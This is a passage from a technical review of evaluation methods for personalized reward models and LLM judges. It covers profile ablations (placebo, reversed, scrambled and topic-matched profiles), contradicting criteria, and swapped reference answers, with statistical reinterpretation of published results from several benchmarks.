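The model scores highest on profile 2 when given the profile, but its default preference already suited that user. Profiles 3 and 4 ran against the default, so they provide much better evidence that the model responds to the profile. Its score on profile 3 rose from 31.3% without the profile to 81.5% with it, so it must have changed its verdict on at least half of the items.

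The default preference also matters when interpreting the other models' scores, because Pitis and colleagues tested those models only with the profiles. Mistral RM, from which they trained their own model, scored 83.6% on profile 2 but 66.1% on profile 3 and 64.1% on profile 4. If its default preference resembles that of their model, much of the 83.6% probably has little to do with the profile. Llama 3 70B Instruct's scores on the same three profiles were more even, at 88.5%, 83.5% and 76.8%.

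GPT-4 Turbo reproduced its own labels only 73.8% of the time on average. It had made the labels by comparing the two answers side by side and writing out its reasoning, but in the test it graded one answer at a time without reasoning. The model and the profile were the same both times, so the disagreement suggests that these labels are less reliable than those for criteria.

Profiles also helped when GPT-4 Turbo wrote them from just two of a user's choices, raising the trained model's average accuracy from 52.8% to 63.7%. With 32 choices, accuracy reached 76.2%, close to the 80.3% the model achieved with the original profiles.

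### Real users' choices in URM-Bench

URM-Bench, the part of *UXBench Pro* that tests reward models, uses logged choices instead of invented users. Hong and colleagues sorted its 800 human-checked pairs into four groups of 200 by why the preferred answer was better: it recognized the user's present state, inferred an underlying need, suited the user's preferred style, or respected a long-term preference. Each pair has one user and one preferred answer, so these are not reversal pairs.

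They tested 18 general language models prompted as judges and one pairwise model they had trained themselves. Each system judged each pair of answers twice, with prompts that differed only in whether they included the user's profile. The answers stayed in the same order both times, ties counted as errors, and the prompted judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first.

| Reason for the preference | Judges, no profile | Judges, profile | Trained model, no profile | Trained model, profile | Human annotators, no profile |
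|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | 69.4% | 68.7% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| Underlying need | 62.6% | 60.6% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Style | 53.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% | 76.0% | 80.7% |
| Long-term preference | 59.0% | 60.4% | 78.5% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

*Accuracy on URM-Bench. The figures for judges are averages over the 18 prompted models.*

Including the description helped almost only with style, where all 19 systems improved, by 10.7 points on average and at most 16. Sixteen of these gains had p-values below 0.05, and seven remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The average changes in the other categories were −0.7 points for present state, −1.9 for underlying need and +1.7 for long-term preference. Of the 57 individual comparisons in these three categories, four had p-values below 0.05 (two gains and two losses), while chance alone would produce up to about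 three.

The 19 out of 19 result on style is impressive, but it is slightly weaker evidence than it appears because every system judged the same 200 pairs. If the profiles happen to be unusually informative for these pairs, all 19 systems benefit. Repeating the test on 200 new pairs would be a better replication than adding another 19 models.

The trained model's overall accuracy rose from 76.9% to 81.9%, or 40 more correct verdicts, 28 on style and 12 on long-term preference. Because these are not reversal pairs, the gain alone can't show that the profile's content was responsible. However, the trained model responds sharply to reversed profiles but not to empty ones, which suggests that the content was responsible.

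A profile ought to capture long-term preferences, but they may have moved so little because the attributes are too coarse. Knowing that someone is a working adult in a large city with an expensive phone gives little indication of whether they want the assistant to ask questions before it starts.

### Unchanged accuracy can hide changed verdicts

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only prompted judge in URM-Bench whose overall accuracy did not improve with the profile. It got 490 of the 800 pairs right without the profile and 489 with it. With the profile, it got 30 more pairs right on style, but 23 fewer on underlying need, 7 fewer on present state and 1 fewer on long-term preference, so at least 61 pairs changed between right and wrong. A tester looking only at the total would miss these changes and conclude that the model ignores profiles.

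Gains and losses can also cancel out within a single group. Qwen3.7-Max had a net gain of 10 correct verdicts on the 200 style pairs, but the McNemar test did not reach significance. This is possible only if at least 22 verdicts changed, including at least 6 that got worse. The trained model's net change was exactly zero on present state and underlying need, but the published averages don't show whether no verdicts changed or equal numbers improved and worsened. Testers should report b and c, the number of changes in each direction, as well as the difference.

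Adding a description may also improve predictions for some groups and worsen them for others. Occhipinti and colleagues found that instructing judges to answer as someone with a given demographic profile made almost no difference on average, for judges trained to follow instructions. They measured how closely a judge's ratings matched those of the real group named in the profile, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Compared with using no profile, the match improved slightly for White annotators and for men, but for Black annotators it fell by 0.033, and by 0.074 on the task of rating offensiveness.

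These judges responded to the profiles, but too strongly. Black annotators rated comments as 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, and the profile correctly raised the judges' ratings, but by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost identical to the average, yet a profile of a woman raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. The original models, before training to follow instructions, improved for every group by race and gender.

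A description that changes more verdicts may simply be causing more errors. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) added personas to judges that rate how relevant search results are. Llama 3.1 8B agreed less with human ratings under nearly every persona, and GPT-4o moved away from the human ratings on queries that needed more interpretation. Ma and colleagues likewise found that reward models became less accurate when given raw profiles.

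### What people could tell without the profile

Human annotators in URM-Bench reached 82.7% without the profiles, so much of the information needed to predict these choices must be in the dialogue. For example, a user who writes in short, impatient sentences reveals something about the style they want.

On present state and underlying need, the trained model without a profile was about as accurate as the annotators, and adding the profile did not help. On style it was 18.7 points behind them, and the profile closed three-quarters of the gap. The profile may help because users differ in their taste in style and it provides information about that taste, or because the model misses clues in the dialogue that people pick up and the profile makes up for this. Both are probably true to some degree, but the annotators' 80.7% on style without profiles suggests that the second explanation accounts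 for a good part of the gain. Hong and colleagues could separate the two by showing annotators the profiles as well. If the annotators' accuracy hardly rose, the profiles would contain little that a careful reader of the dialogue had missed.

More reasoning did not help most judges find these clues. Hong and colleagues reran four of them with more computation before the verdict, and only DeepSeek-v4-pro became more accurate without a profile. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 58.6% without the profile and from 64.6% to 61.8% with it. Its gain from the profile grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points only because accuracy fell further without the profile, so the larger gain does not show that it used the profile better.

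### Written profiles, retrieved memories and thin personas

Developers don't always have a written profile, and may instead search a user's past activity for relevant items. *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges with the persona's profile, with retrieved memories, and with neither, on a benchmark of 8,298 answer pairs built around 200 invented personas. Judges did best with the profile throughout, while those given retrieved memories mostly did no better than those given neither.

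In one example, a user from northeast China asks what to eat to recover after skiing. The search returns notes on the right topic, a fat-loss diet, but nothing about where the user lives, so the judge can't favour the answer that suits a cold climate and the local food.

The design of the comparison somewhat favours profiles. Nine annotators read the persona's profile before choosing the better answer in each pair, so the labels come from the profile, and the memories are at best indirect evidence of them. The difference could be smaller with real users, whose choices don't come from a profile.

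Some of the pairs also need little personal information. Tao and colleagues scored every answer with a reward model that rates qualities such as correctness and verbosity separately. Among the easy pairs for questions tailored to a persona, the preferred answer had the higher verbosity score 84% of the time. The best judge reached 95.5% accuracy on these pairs with the profile. On the hard pairs, the preferred answer had the higher verbosity score only 61% of the time, but the best judge reached only 71.3% accuracy, so a profile could give only limited help in either case. The hard pairs were difficult partly because the annotators agreed only moderately on them.

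Many descriptions contain much less than these profiles. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, asked language models to predict real people's choices from personas made up largely of demographic facts, and then removed most of the facts. One of their datasets, PRISM, contains people's preferences between chatbot answers. GPT-4 predicted 72.7% of these preferences correctly, both with the full persona and with only the person's religion. Dong and colleagues attribute this to differences in quality between the answers, which often made the preferred one obvious regardless of who was asking.

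Survey questions about opinions, where neither answer is better written, gave a different result. GPT-4's accuracy fell by less than 5 points, from 63.4% with the full persona to 58.8% with religion alone. Its stated confidence fell far more. It gave a certainty of at least 80 out of 100 on 480 of about 3,000 items with the full persona, but on only 10 with religion alone. It was right on 80% of the 480. A judge's confidence may therefore help a tester find the items on which a thin persona is informative.

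Low accuracy with such a persona doesn't mean that the judge ignored it. For 300 of the survey items, Dong and colleagues had three people predict each answer from the same persona. The majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4.

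## Replacing the profile with an empty, mismatched or reversed one

If adding a user profile improves accuracy, the gain may come from the tastes it describes, the topics it mentions or the mere presence of text. Deleting the profile removes all three, so a better method is to keep a profile in the prompt and change its contents, while keeping the question, the answers and their order the same.

### A ladder of five replacements

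The replacements below range from text with no information about the user to text with the wrong information. "Accuracy" means agreement with the choices of the user whose profile was replaced.

| Replacement | What it isolates | If the model applies profiles | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo description | Presence of text | Accuracy falls to the level without a profile | Accuracy stays at the level with the true profile |
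| Random user's profile | Ownership, mixed with topic | Accuracy falls to the no-profile level or below | Accuracy stays the same |
| Another user's profile with matching content | Ownership, with topic held fixed | Accuracy falls on pairs where the two users' tastes differ | Accuracy stays the same, even if a random profile lowered it |
| True profile with one attribute changed | That attribute | Verdicts change where the attribute matters, in the direction it implies | Verdicts stay the same or change in no consistent direction |
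| True profile with all attributes reversed | The content as a whole | Accuracy falls below the no-profile level | Accuracy stays the same |

Accuracy without any profile is a necessary second baseline. Suppose a model gets 70% of pairs right without a profile, 78% with the true one and 64% with a random user's. Accuracy drops 14 points when the random profile replaces the true one, but the true profile adds only 8 points over no profile. The other 6 points are harm from the misleading profile. That harm is evidence that the model uses profiles, but it doesn't measure how useful the right profile is.

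For a reversed profile, the size of the fall has a simple interpretation. Suppose the profile decides the verdict on a share q of the pairs, and on those pairs it favours the user's actual choice a share c of the time. These pairs add qc to accuracy with the true profile and q(1 − c) with the reversed one, so reversal lowers accuracy by

q(2c − 1).

If the profile always favours the right answer, reversing it lowers accuracy by q, the share of verdicts the profile decides. If the profile favours the right answer 80% of the time, a fall of 12 points means that it decided 20% of the verdicts. If it favours the right answer only half the time, reversal doesn't change accuracy, however many verdicts it flips, so the flip rate is needed as well.

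Wang and colleagues reversed past choices by swapping their labels, and about 86% of the initially correct verdicts stayed the same. The swap leaves every word of the old questions and answers in place, so a change of topic can't explain any flips. A written profile can't be reversed as cleanly, because changing its attributes also changes its words.

### A placebo and a full reversal

Hong and colleagues tested their trained pairwise model with a placebo and with a reversal of all seven attributes. The placebo changed overall accuracy by only 0.1 points (p = 1.000), while the full reversal changed it by 7.26 points. On style pairs, the full reversal changed accuracy by 17.36 points (p < 0.0001).

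They conclude that the model responds to the content of profiles, not just to the presence of text. For the placebo, this follows only if the 0.1 points are the difference from the run without a profile, but the paper doesn't state the baseline. If they are the difference from the run with the true profile, the result would show the opposite, that the model can do without the content.

The paper also doesn't state whether reversing the profiles raised or lowered accuracy, only that accuracy "changes" or "shifts". It almost certainly fell. The model scored 76.0% on style pairs with true profiles, so a rise of 17.36 points would take it above 93%, and profiles with every attribute wrong would then predict people's choices much better than the correct ones. A fall would leave the model at about 58.6% on style, slightly below the 62.0% it scored without a profile. Over all pairs, accuracy would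 drop from 81.9% with true profiles to about 74.6%, also slightly below the 76.9% without a profile. This is the pattern to expect from a model that applies profiles.

These sums are approximate, because a change of 17.36 points can't have come from a single run on the benchmark's 200 style pairs, where accuracy moves in steps of 0.5 points. Hong and colleagues may have left out pairs with incomplete profiles, since an unknown attribute has no opposite.

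Taken at face value, a fall of 17.36 points means that at least one in six style verdicts changed. If the profiles favour the right answer 80% of the time, the formula implies that they decide 29% of the verdicts. Even with the profiles reversed, the model would still agree with more than half of the original users' style choices. That isn't necessarily a fault, because the clues in the dialogue remain.

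The reversal supports only limited conclusions, partly because many attributes have no clear opposite. A heavy user of AI tools can become a light one, and a critical user a lenient one, but it is hard to say what the reverse of a working adult or a resident of a medium-sized town would be. Hong and colleagues don't explain how they handled such values.

A reversed profile can also contradict the dialogue. For example, a conversation full of code might come with the profile of someone who left school early and rarely uses AI. Accuracy could then fall because the contradiction disrupts the model's scoring, not because the model infers the opposite taste. The placebo can't rule this out, since it contradicts nothing. A random user's profile would be a better control because it also clashes with the dialogue, but without pointing consistently the other way. If the model uses the profile's content,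 a reversed profile should lower accuracy clearly more than a random one.

The placebo's p-value of 1.000 also doesn't show that the placebo left the verdicts unchanged, because McNemar's exact test gives that value whenever the numbers of improved and worsened verdicts are equal or differ by one. The p-value would be the same if the placebo had corrected 40 verdicts and worsened 41.

### Changing one attribute

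Changing expertise alone moved accuracy on style pairs by 10.96 points, nearly two-thirds of the effect of the full reversal, while changing geography had essentially no effect. As with the full reversal, the paper doesn't report whether accuracy rose or fell, though a fall is much more likely. The difference between expertise and geography is encouraging, because a beginner and an expert may well want the same question answered in different ways, whereas the size of a user's home town seldom matters to how an answer should be written.

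The meaning of "expertise" is less clear. The seven attributes are feedback habits, age, spending power, intensity of AI use, role in life, region and schooling. Expertise presumably refers to schooling, intensity of AI use or a combination of the two, but neither directly measures skill. The profile schema classes people as heavy users if they sent at least 218 prompts in the past 30 days, or at least 75 if they also have a competing assistant installed, so someone who chats about films every evening would qualify.

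This may be why a stricter test found so little effect. Hong and colleagues ran what they call a congruence test on technical proficiency, which presumably checks whether verdicts move towards the answer that suits the stated level. On 258 pairs the change was −2.3 points (p = 0.34). This is the only change in the series published with a sign, and it suggests that verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction.

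A change of −2.3 points on 258 pairs is a net difference of six pairs. If the p-value comes from McNemar's exact test, which Hong and colleagues use elsewhere, the attribute changed 28 verdicts, 11 one way and 17 the other. That would be about one verdict in nine, with no clear direction. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but it shows no change close to the 10.96 points.

The two results can both be correct. The model learned from real choices and may have picked up a pattern that predicts them but doesn't match anyone's idea of what an expert wants. For example, well-educated users of this assistant may tend to pick shorter answers. Giving the model the wrong attribute would then lower its accuracy, but a test based on the assumption that experts want more technical detail would find no effect because that assumption is wrong.

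Reversal pairs would make the single-attribute test much easier to interpret. The tester would write one answer for a beginner and one for an expert, make sure people agree on which is which, and then change only the expertise level in the profile.

### What survives when the profile is scrambled

Hong and colleagues used scrambled profiles in a separate experiment. Seven AI assistants answered 1,000 user queries twice, once with the user's profile in the prompt and once without. The trained reward model then compared the two answers. The experiment kept the answers fixed and varied only the profile shown to the reward model.

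| Profile shown to the reward model | Preference for the answer written without a profile |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
| True profile | 54.8% |
| Scrambled profile | about 59.2% |

The true profile lowered the preference for profile-free answers by 7.7 points. According to Hong and colleagues, scrambling removed 57% of this shift, or 4.4 points, which gives the 59.2% in the last row. They take this to suggest that the shift comes from the match between user and profile rather than the presence of profile text. That explanation fits the 57%, but the other 43%, or 3.3 points, remained with the wrong profile.

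Part of the remainder may come from having a profile in the prompt, whoever it describes. All the assistants except GPT-5.5 systematically shortened their answers when they had a profile, and some answers presumably referred to the user's circumstances. A reward model may penalize such answers less when its prompt contains any profile. The placebo result doesn't rule this out, because it was about accuracy on logged choices between ordinary answers. A placebo could leave that accuracy unchanged and still raise the model's scores for personalized answers.

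Many scrambled profiles were probably still partly right, too. Users with "silent" or "light" feedback habits make up 65.6% of the benchmark's population, so a silent user who receives a random person's profile will get one from these two groups about two times in three. The reward model preferred the personalized answer about equally often for both groups, in 39.5% of comparisons for silent users and 38.1% for light ones. Other attributes will also match by chance, since each attribute has only three to five possible values. Two random profiles would agree on about two of the seven attributes even if all the values were equally common, and on more if some values dominate.

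The two explanations combine in a simple way. Let t be the share of the original shift that any profile text would produce, and let o be the share of cases in which a scrambled profile works as well as the true one. Scrambling then removes

(1 − t)(1 − o)

of the shift. The observed 57% fits t = 0.43 with no overlap, or an overlap of 0.43 with no effect of text, or anything in between, such as t = 0.24 and o = 0.25. The experiment can't distinguish these cases.

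Matching accounts for 66% of the effect among expressive users, who often give both positive and negative feedback, but only 34% among silent users. Chance overlap would produce a difference like this, because few scrambled profiles describe another expressive user and many describe another silent or light one. But a silent user's profile may also contain less to match, since it mainly records that the person rarely clicks on anything. The experiment needs two additions to distinguish between these explanations.

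Adding a placebo to the same comparison would measure t directly. Replacement profiles that differ from the true one on every attribute would bring o close to zero.

Even a perfect version of this experiment would test only whether the reward model responds to the profile, because no user chose between these answers. The assistants wrote the personalized answers from the same profile that the reward model later saw, so the model could favour them because it detected the shared content, whether or not the user would have liked them.

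### Holding the topic fixed

A random user's profile differs from the true one in both subject matter and taste. In the most careful attempt to separate the two, *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) tested a news classifier rather than a reward model. They trained a system built around a fixed language model to sort news articles into 15 categories, with six earlier articles from the user's history as context, and then replaced that history at test time.

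| History supplied | Accuracy | Loss compared with the user's own |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | 79.4% | – |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and content | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |
| None, in the same model | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 |

Testing only with the random history would show an effect of 10.1 points, mostly because the random history harms the model, leaving it 7.9 points below one that never had histories. Most of the effect also concerns topic. When Romanova and colleagues supplied only the category labels of the six articles, without their text, the gap between the user's own history and a random one was still 8.7 points. With category and content matched, the advantage of the user's own history shrank to 0.9 points, and they could not exclude zero with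 one of their two methods of estimating uncertainty.

In the last two rows of the table, deleting the history from a model trained with histories made them look twice as valuable as they were, because the model had never learned to work without them. A no-profile baseline could exaggerate the value of profiles in the same way if the reward model was trained with them, so the fairest comparison is with a second model trained without profiles.

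A history may also help a model recognize a person from its training data. Romanova and colleagues' results are consistent with this but do not prove it. For users in the training data, their own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points. For new users, the advantage was 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2. In another run, they gave each user a fixed history from someone similar during both training and testing. Accuracy was 78.9%, almost as high as with the users' own histories, but it fell to 76.1% when they switched from the substitutes to the users' own histories. The model may have used the substitute history to identify the user, though it could also have adapted to the topics in that history. A swap test on a reward model should therefore use people whose choices were not in its training data.

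In a small pilot on tagging films, accuracy barely depended on whose history the model was given. On 692 queries from new users, it was 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with none. Any history raised accuracy by about 5 points. The pilot involved a single training run, but it shows how comparing accuracy with and without a history can suggest personalization where there is none.

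Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, tested a similar series of profile replacements on a language model that generates outputs for six tasks, such as writing headlines and predicting product ratings. They measured how much a user's past records raised the log-probability of the correct output, compared with an empty profile. The gain per token was 0.041 with the user's own records, 0.024 with matched records from other users, 0.012 with random users' records and 0.005 with a stranger's entire profile. Matched records preserved 59% of the gain. Even the stranger's profile helped slightly, probably because it contained examples of the task. Output quality changed little, with an index that fell from 100 to 99.1 for matched records and 98.0 for the stranger's profile.

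Liu and colleagues used a matching rule worth copying. They matched records on what was known before the user acted, such as content, length and relevance to the request, and never on the action. If they had matched on the action too, they would have picked people with the same tastes, leaving no difference to detect. Some records have no good match under this rule. They found matches for 87.5% of records, and the results apply only to those.

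A large gap between the right profile and a random one doesn't show that the right profile is useful. In *BehaviorBench*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the decisions of people who bet on future events in online markets. For the side a person finally backed, a profile written from that person's own history improved accuracy and a random person's profile did worse, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. For individual trades, the right profile still beat a random one by a wide margin, but it was less accurate than simply supplying the recent trades. Yang and colleagues did not match the random profiles on topic, although the profiles list favourite topics.

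Hong and colleagues report no matched-profile test for their reward model. Such a test could use pairs of users who ask about the same subjects but prefer different answers, such as two programmers, one who usually picks the short answer and one who usually picks the long one. The tester swaps their profiles. If the swap leaves the verdicts unchanged but substituting a random user's profile changes them, the model has learned to use the subjects in a profile but not the tastes.

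## Giving the model descriptions that contradict its own idea of quality

Suppose a reward model scores the clearer of two answers higher by default, and the description also favors clarity. The model will pick the clearer answer whether or not the description affects its scores, so this test can't show whether the description had any effect. To show that, the description has to contradict the model's default preference.

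A tester can sort the items by whether the description agrees with the verdict the model gives without a description. Let A be the accuracy on items where the two agree, and C the accuracy on items where they conflict. A model that ignores the description has A = 100% and C = 0%. Every reversal pair contains one item of each kind, so accuracy on a complete set is (A + C)/2. Since A can't exceed 100%, an overall accuracy of 90% means C is at least 80%.

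A contradictory description is much harder for the model to follow when it favors a clearly worse answer, because it has to overcome a much larger gap in the model's usual scores. The reversal data of Pitis and colleagues pair two good answers, so the gap there is smaller.

### Asking for nonsense and for bad answers

Pitis and colleagues tried this in 2024 on 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and on Preference Bench, where one answer is usually better whatever the description. They added one of two criteria to each prompt. The negative criterion asked for low-quality answers that show how an assistant should not respond, and ended with "You should give poor responses higher ratings." The nonsense criterion asked for answers that make no sense and for random ratings unrelated to the answer. They expected low agreement with the recorded preferences under the negative criterion and 50% agreement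 under the nonsense criterion.

| Model | Arena, no criterion | Arena, nonsense | Arena, negative | Preference Bench, no criterion | Preference Bench, nonsense | Preference Bench, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 77.1% | 71.8% | 71.9% | 88.8% | 59.7% | 46.7% |
| Mistral RM | 77.6% | 66.7% | 64.8% | 89.4% | 80.8% | 50.5% |
| Mistral RM, tuned on reversal pairs | 77.2% | 53.5% | 51.8% | 91.3% | 54.2% | 29.3% |
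| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8% | 45.2% | 35.2% | 91.6% | 28.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 85.4% | 49.3% | 30.9% |

*Agreement with the recorded preferences.*

The right target for the negative criterion is not 0%. A model that agrees with 77% of the recorded preferences by default would agree with 23% if it reversed every verdict. More generally, if the default agreement is a and the model reverses a share f of its verdicts, equally often where the default is right and where it is wrong, the new agreement is

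a − f(2a − 1).

Solving for f gives a rough estimate of how often each model followed the description. Llama 3 70B Instruct reversed about 77% of its verdicts on Chatbot Arena and 73% on Preference Bench, and GPT-4 Turbo reversed 74% and 77%. The tuned model reversed 47% and 75%, compared with 23% and 49% for the Mistral RM it was tuned from. UltraRM, a scalar reward model with 13 billion parameters, reversed about 10% on Chatbot Arena but 54% on Preference Bench. UltraRM's two rates may differ because GPT-4 wrote some of the Preference Bench answers to be poor, which makes them easy to recognize.

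A model can follow ordinary criteria well and still fail this test. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 85.0% on reversal pairs with criteria, but the negative criterion lowered its agreement only from 72.7% to 69.8% on Chatbot Arena and from 88.3% to 86.5% on Preference Bench. It therefore reversed roughly 6% of its verdicts on Chatbot Arena and 2% on Preference Bench.

The nonsense results are harder to interpret. A scalar reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so it can't rate at random. It could reach 50% agreement only if the sign of its margins no longer depended on quality. But suppose the criterion shrinks a margin from 2.0 to 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that the better answer wins falls from 88% to 50.5%, almost what random rating would imply. The margin keeps its sign, so the model still prefers the same answer and the test counts this as a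 failure. UltraRM's 71.8% on Chatbot Arena could hide this kind of response, and a tester would have to look at the margins to find out.

GPT-4 Turbo's scores of 49.8% and 49.3% show that the criterion changed its grades, but not that it graded randomly. Ties between its whole-number grades were broken at random, which could also have produced scores near 50%. For example, a judge that gave every answer a 5 would score about 50%.

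A model whose agreement falls far below 50% is also responding to the description. Llama 3 70B Instruct fell from 91.6% to 28.9% on Preference Bench, so it changed at least 62.7% of its verdicts. The criterion combines two conflicting instructions, to reward nonsensical answers and to rate at random. Following the first tends to push agreement below 50%, because the judge picks the worse answer, while following the second would leave it near 50%. Ranking the models by their distance from 50% would put Llama behind UltraRM, at 59.7%, even though Llama probably followed the first instruction.

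The negative criterion has a similar flaw, since it describes the wanted answer and also changes what a high number means. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the second change on its own. They reversed the grading scale for seven judges, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and kept the criteria the same. They then converted the grades back and compared them with the original ones. Judges don't always reproduce their own grades, so the researchers also ran the original scale twice and subtracted the disagreement between those two runs.

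Reversing the scale reduced exact agreement by more than 2 points in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. For gpt-4o-mini grading summaries, agreement was 90.1% between two identical runs and 65.2% after reversal. Agreement for the newer gpt-5.4 fell only from 86.2% to 81.9%. A judge that fails the negative test may therefore correctly interpret the request for a bad answer but still give high scores to good ones. How much this affects verdicts is uncertain, because moving both answers by one grade changes the exact match without changing which answer wins. A better negative criterion would leave the scale alone and have the judge score how well each answer serves as an example of what to avoid.

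### Contradicting criteria on newer models

Later tests have mostly used less extreme contradictions. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, began with 10,794 human comparisons from LMArena, all involving creative or everyday requests that did not need technical accuracy. Given each request and both answers, GPT-4o wrote one set of criteria favouring the first answer and another favouring the second. Each comparison with a clear winner therefore supplies one description that agrees with the person's choice and one that contradicts it.

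GPT-4.1 chose the answer that fitted the criteria 91.96% of the time, and a reward model that Jia and colleagues trained for the task did so 97.27% of the time. If the items divide evenly between the two kinds of criteria, GPT-4.1 was right on at least about 84% of the contradicting ones. That is a good result, but the task was fairly easy because GPT-4o wrote the criteria while looking at the answers, so the criteria name features that one answer has. The default preference was probably weak too, since two annotators who reviewed 50 of the comparisons found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them.

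Jia and colleagues nevertheless describe the contradicting half as more challenging, and they conclude that prompted judges have a significant internal bias. Their way of dividing the items probably understates this bias. They sorted criteria by whether each contradicted the person's choice, but without criteria, seven existing reward models matched only 60% to 69% of those choices. For models like these, at least three in ten of the criteria labeled as contradicting would agree with the model's default preference. Sorting by each model's own default preference would give a cleaner comparison.

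RABench, the benchmark from Yu and colleagues, tests 50 written principles but doesn't isolate cases where the principle contradicts the reward model's default preference either. Ten language models wrote its answers, each instructed to follow the principle. A generally stronger language model will often follow a principle better too, so the principle and the reward model's default preference may well favour the same answer.

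Bagaria and colleagues reversed the criterion and kept the answer fixed. They took 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, with answers by Gemma and Llama, and had Mistral-7B rewrite one criterion for each to require the opposite. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then judged whether the answer met each version. Its judgment changed as intended for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's.

In most of the failures, the judge found that the answer violated both versions of the criterion (82.4% of Gemma's cases and 64.7% of Llama's). It passed the same answer under both in only 0.8% and 3.1%. This looks more like a bias toward answering "no" than toward a particular idea of good medicine. Some of the double failures may be correct, because an answer that never mentions a drug fails both a criterion that requires recommending it and one that requires warning against it.

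The judge was also unreliable when the criterion stayed the same. In a second experiment, Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy each criterion and one to violate it. The judge passed 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, so it barely distinguished them. Either the judge was too weak for the task or the answers did not differ as intended, although Bagaria and colleagues inspected them by hand. The low rates for reversed criteria therefore can't be attributed to resistance to contradiction alone, and they are weak evidence about the much stronger judges available in 2026.

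### Reference answers that conflict with what the judge has learned

A reference answer plays a similar role to a preference description, because it defines what a judge should count as correct. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges would accept a reference that contradicted facts from their training. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced the reference answer, Shere Khan, with Bing Russell. The judge had to compare each answer with the reference, so it should have marked "Bing Russell" correct and "Shere Khan" incorrect.

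They did this for questions from four datasets, using two kinds of replacement. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset, and a plausible swap used a wrong but believable answer written by GPT-5. People checked the items. Random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions, produced the largest drops.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepts the answer that matches the swapped reference | Accepts the originally correct answer |
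|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

*SciQ with random swaps. An ideal judge would accept 100% in the fourth column and 0% in the last.*

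Lee and colleagues conclude that judges rely too heavily on their stored knowledge and ignore the reference. Three of their results support this. When they replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer, the drop in accuracy almost vanished, so the judges could follow an altered reference as long as it matched their own answer. The drop was larger when the new reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a judge has less reason to be certain about.

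The last two columns of the table, however, suggest more variation among the judges. A judge that ignored the reference and graded from its own knowledge would accept every originally correct answer and reject every answer that matched the swapped reference, scoring 0% accuracy. None of the judges came close to that. GPT-4o rejected about 86% of both kinds of answer, as if an answer had to satisfy both the reference and its own knowledge. The small reasoning model accepted most answers that satisfied either one. Qwen-2.5-72B came closest to Lee and colleagues' account, accepting the originally correct answer far more often than the one that matched the swapped reference.

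GPT-5 largely passed the test. Its accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, with either kind of swap. Lee and colleagues found that larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones in the same family. Training a model to reason seems to help, though. On the SciQ random swaps, Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points of accuracy and its reasoning version lost 13.8.

Prompting an older judge, GPT-4o, to write out its reasoning first instead increased its loss on the same items from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which this step had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the reasoning used outside facts to dispute the reference. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the loss but still left it at 34.1 points.

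### Reversing a user's past choices

A description can also contradict a model's expectations about a user. Wang and colleagues did this in their label-swapping test by reversing a user's past choices, and on average only 14.05% of the initially correct verdicts changed. Random guessing would have changed about half of them, so something other than the labels was keeping these verdicts the same.

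Including the past comparisons roughly doubled training accuracy on the dataset UF-P-2, to 97% for a Qwen model and almost 100% for a Llama model, so the models were not simply ignoring them. Wang and colleagues infer that a model can use the content of a user's history, which the swap does not change, without using the information about which response the user preferred.

The way the data was built makes memorization a likely explanation. Each training example came with four past comparisons drawn from a shared pool of 100. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four items from 100, and UF-P-2 has only 7,516 training examples, so almost every example had its own combination. A model could have used the combination to identify each example and memorized the right verdict for it. This would explain the near-perfect training accuracy, the low flip rate and the poor results on new examples.

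| Dataset | Qwen, no history | Qwen, with history | Llama, no history | Llama, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 49.9% | 53.3% | 49.9% | 51.9% |
| UF-P-4 | 58.4% | 60.5% | 58.5% | 60.1% |
| PersonalLLM | 48.8% | 51.1% | 50.0% | 56.0% |

*Accuracy on test data, averaged over three training runs.*

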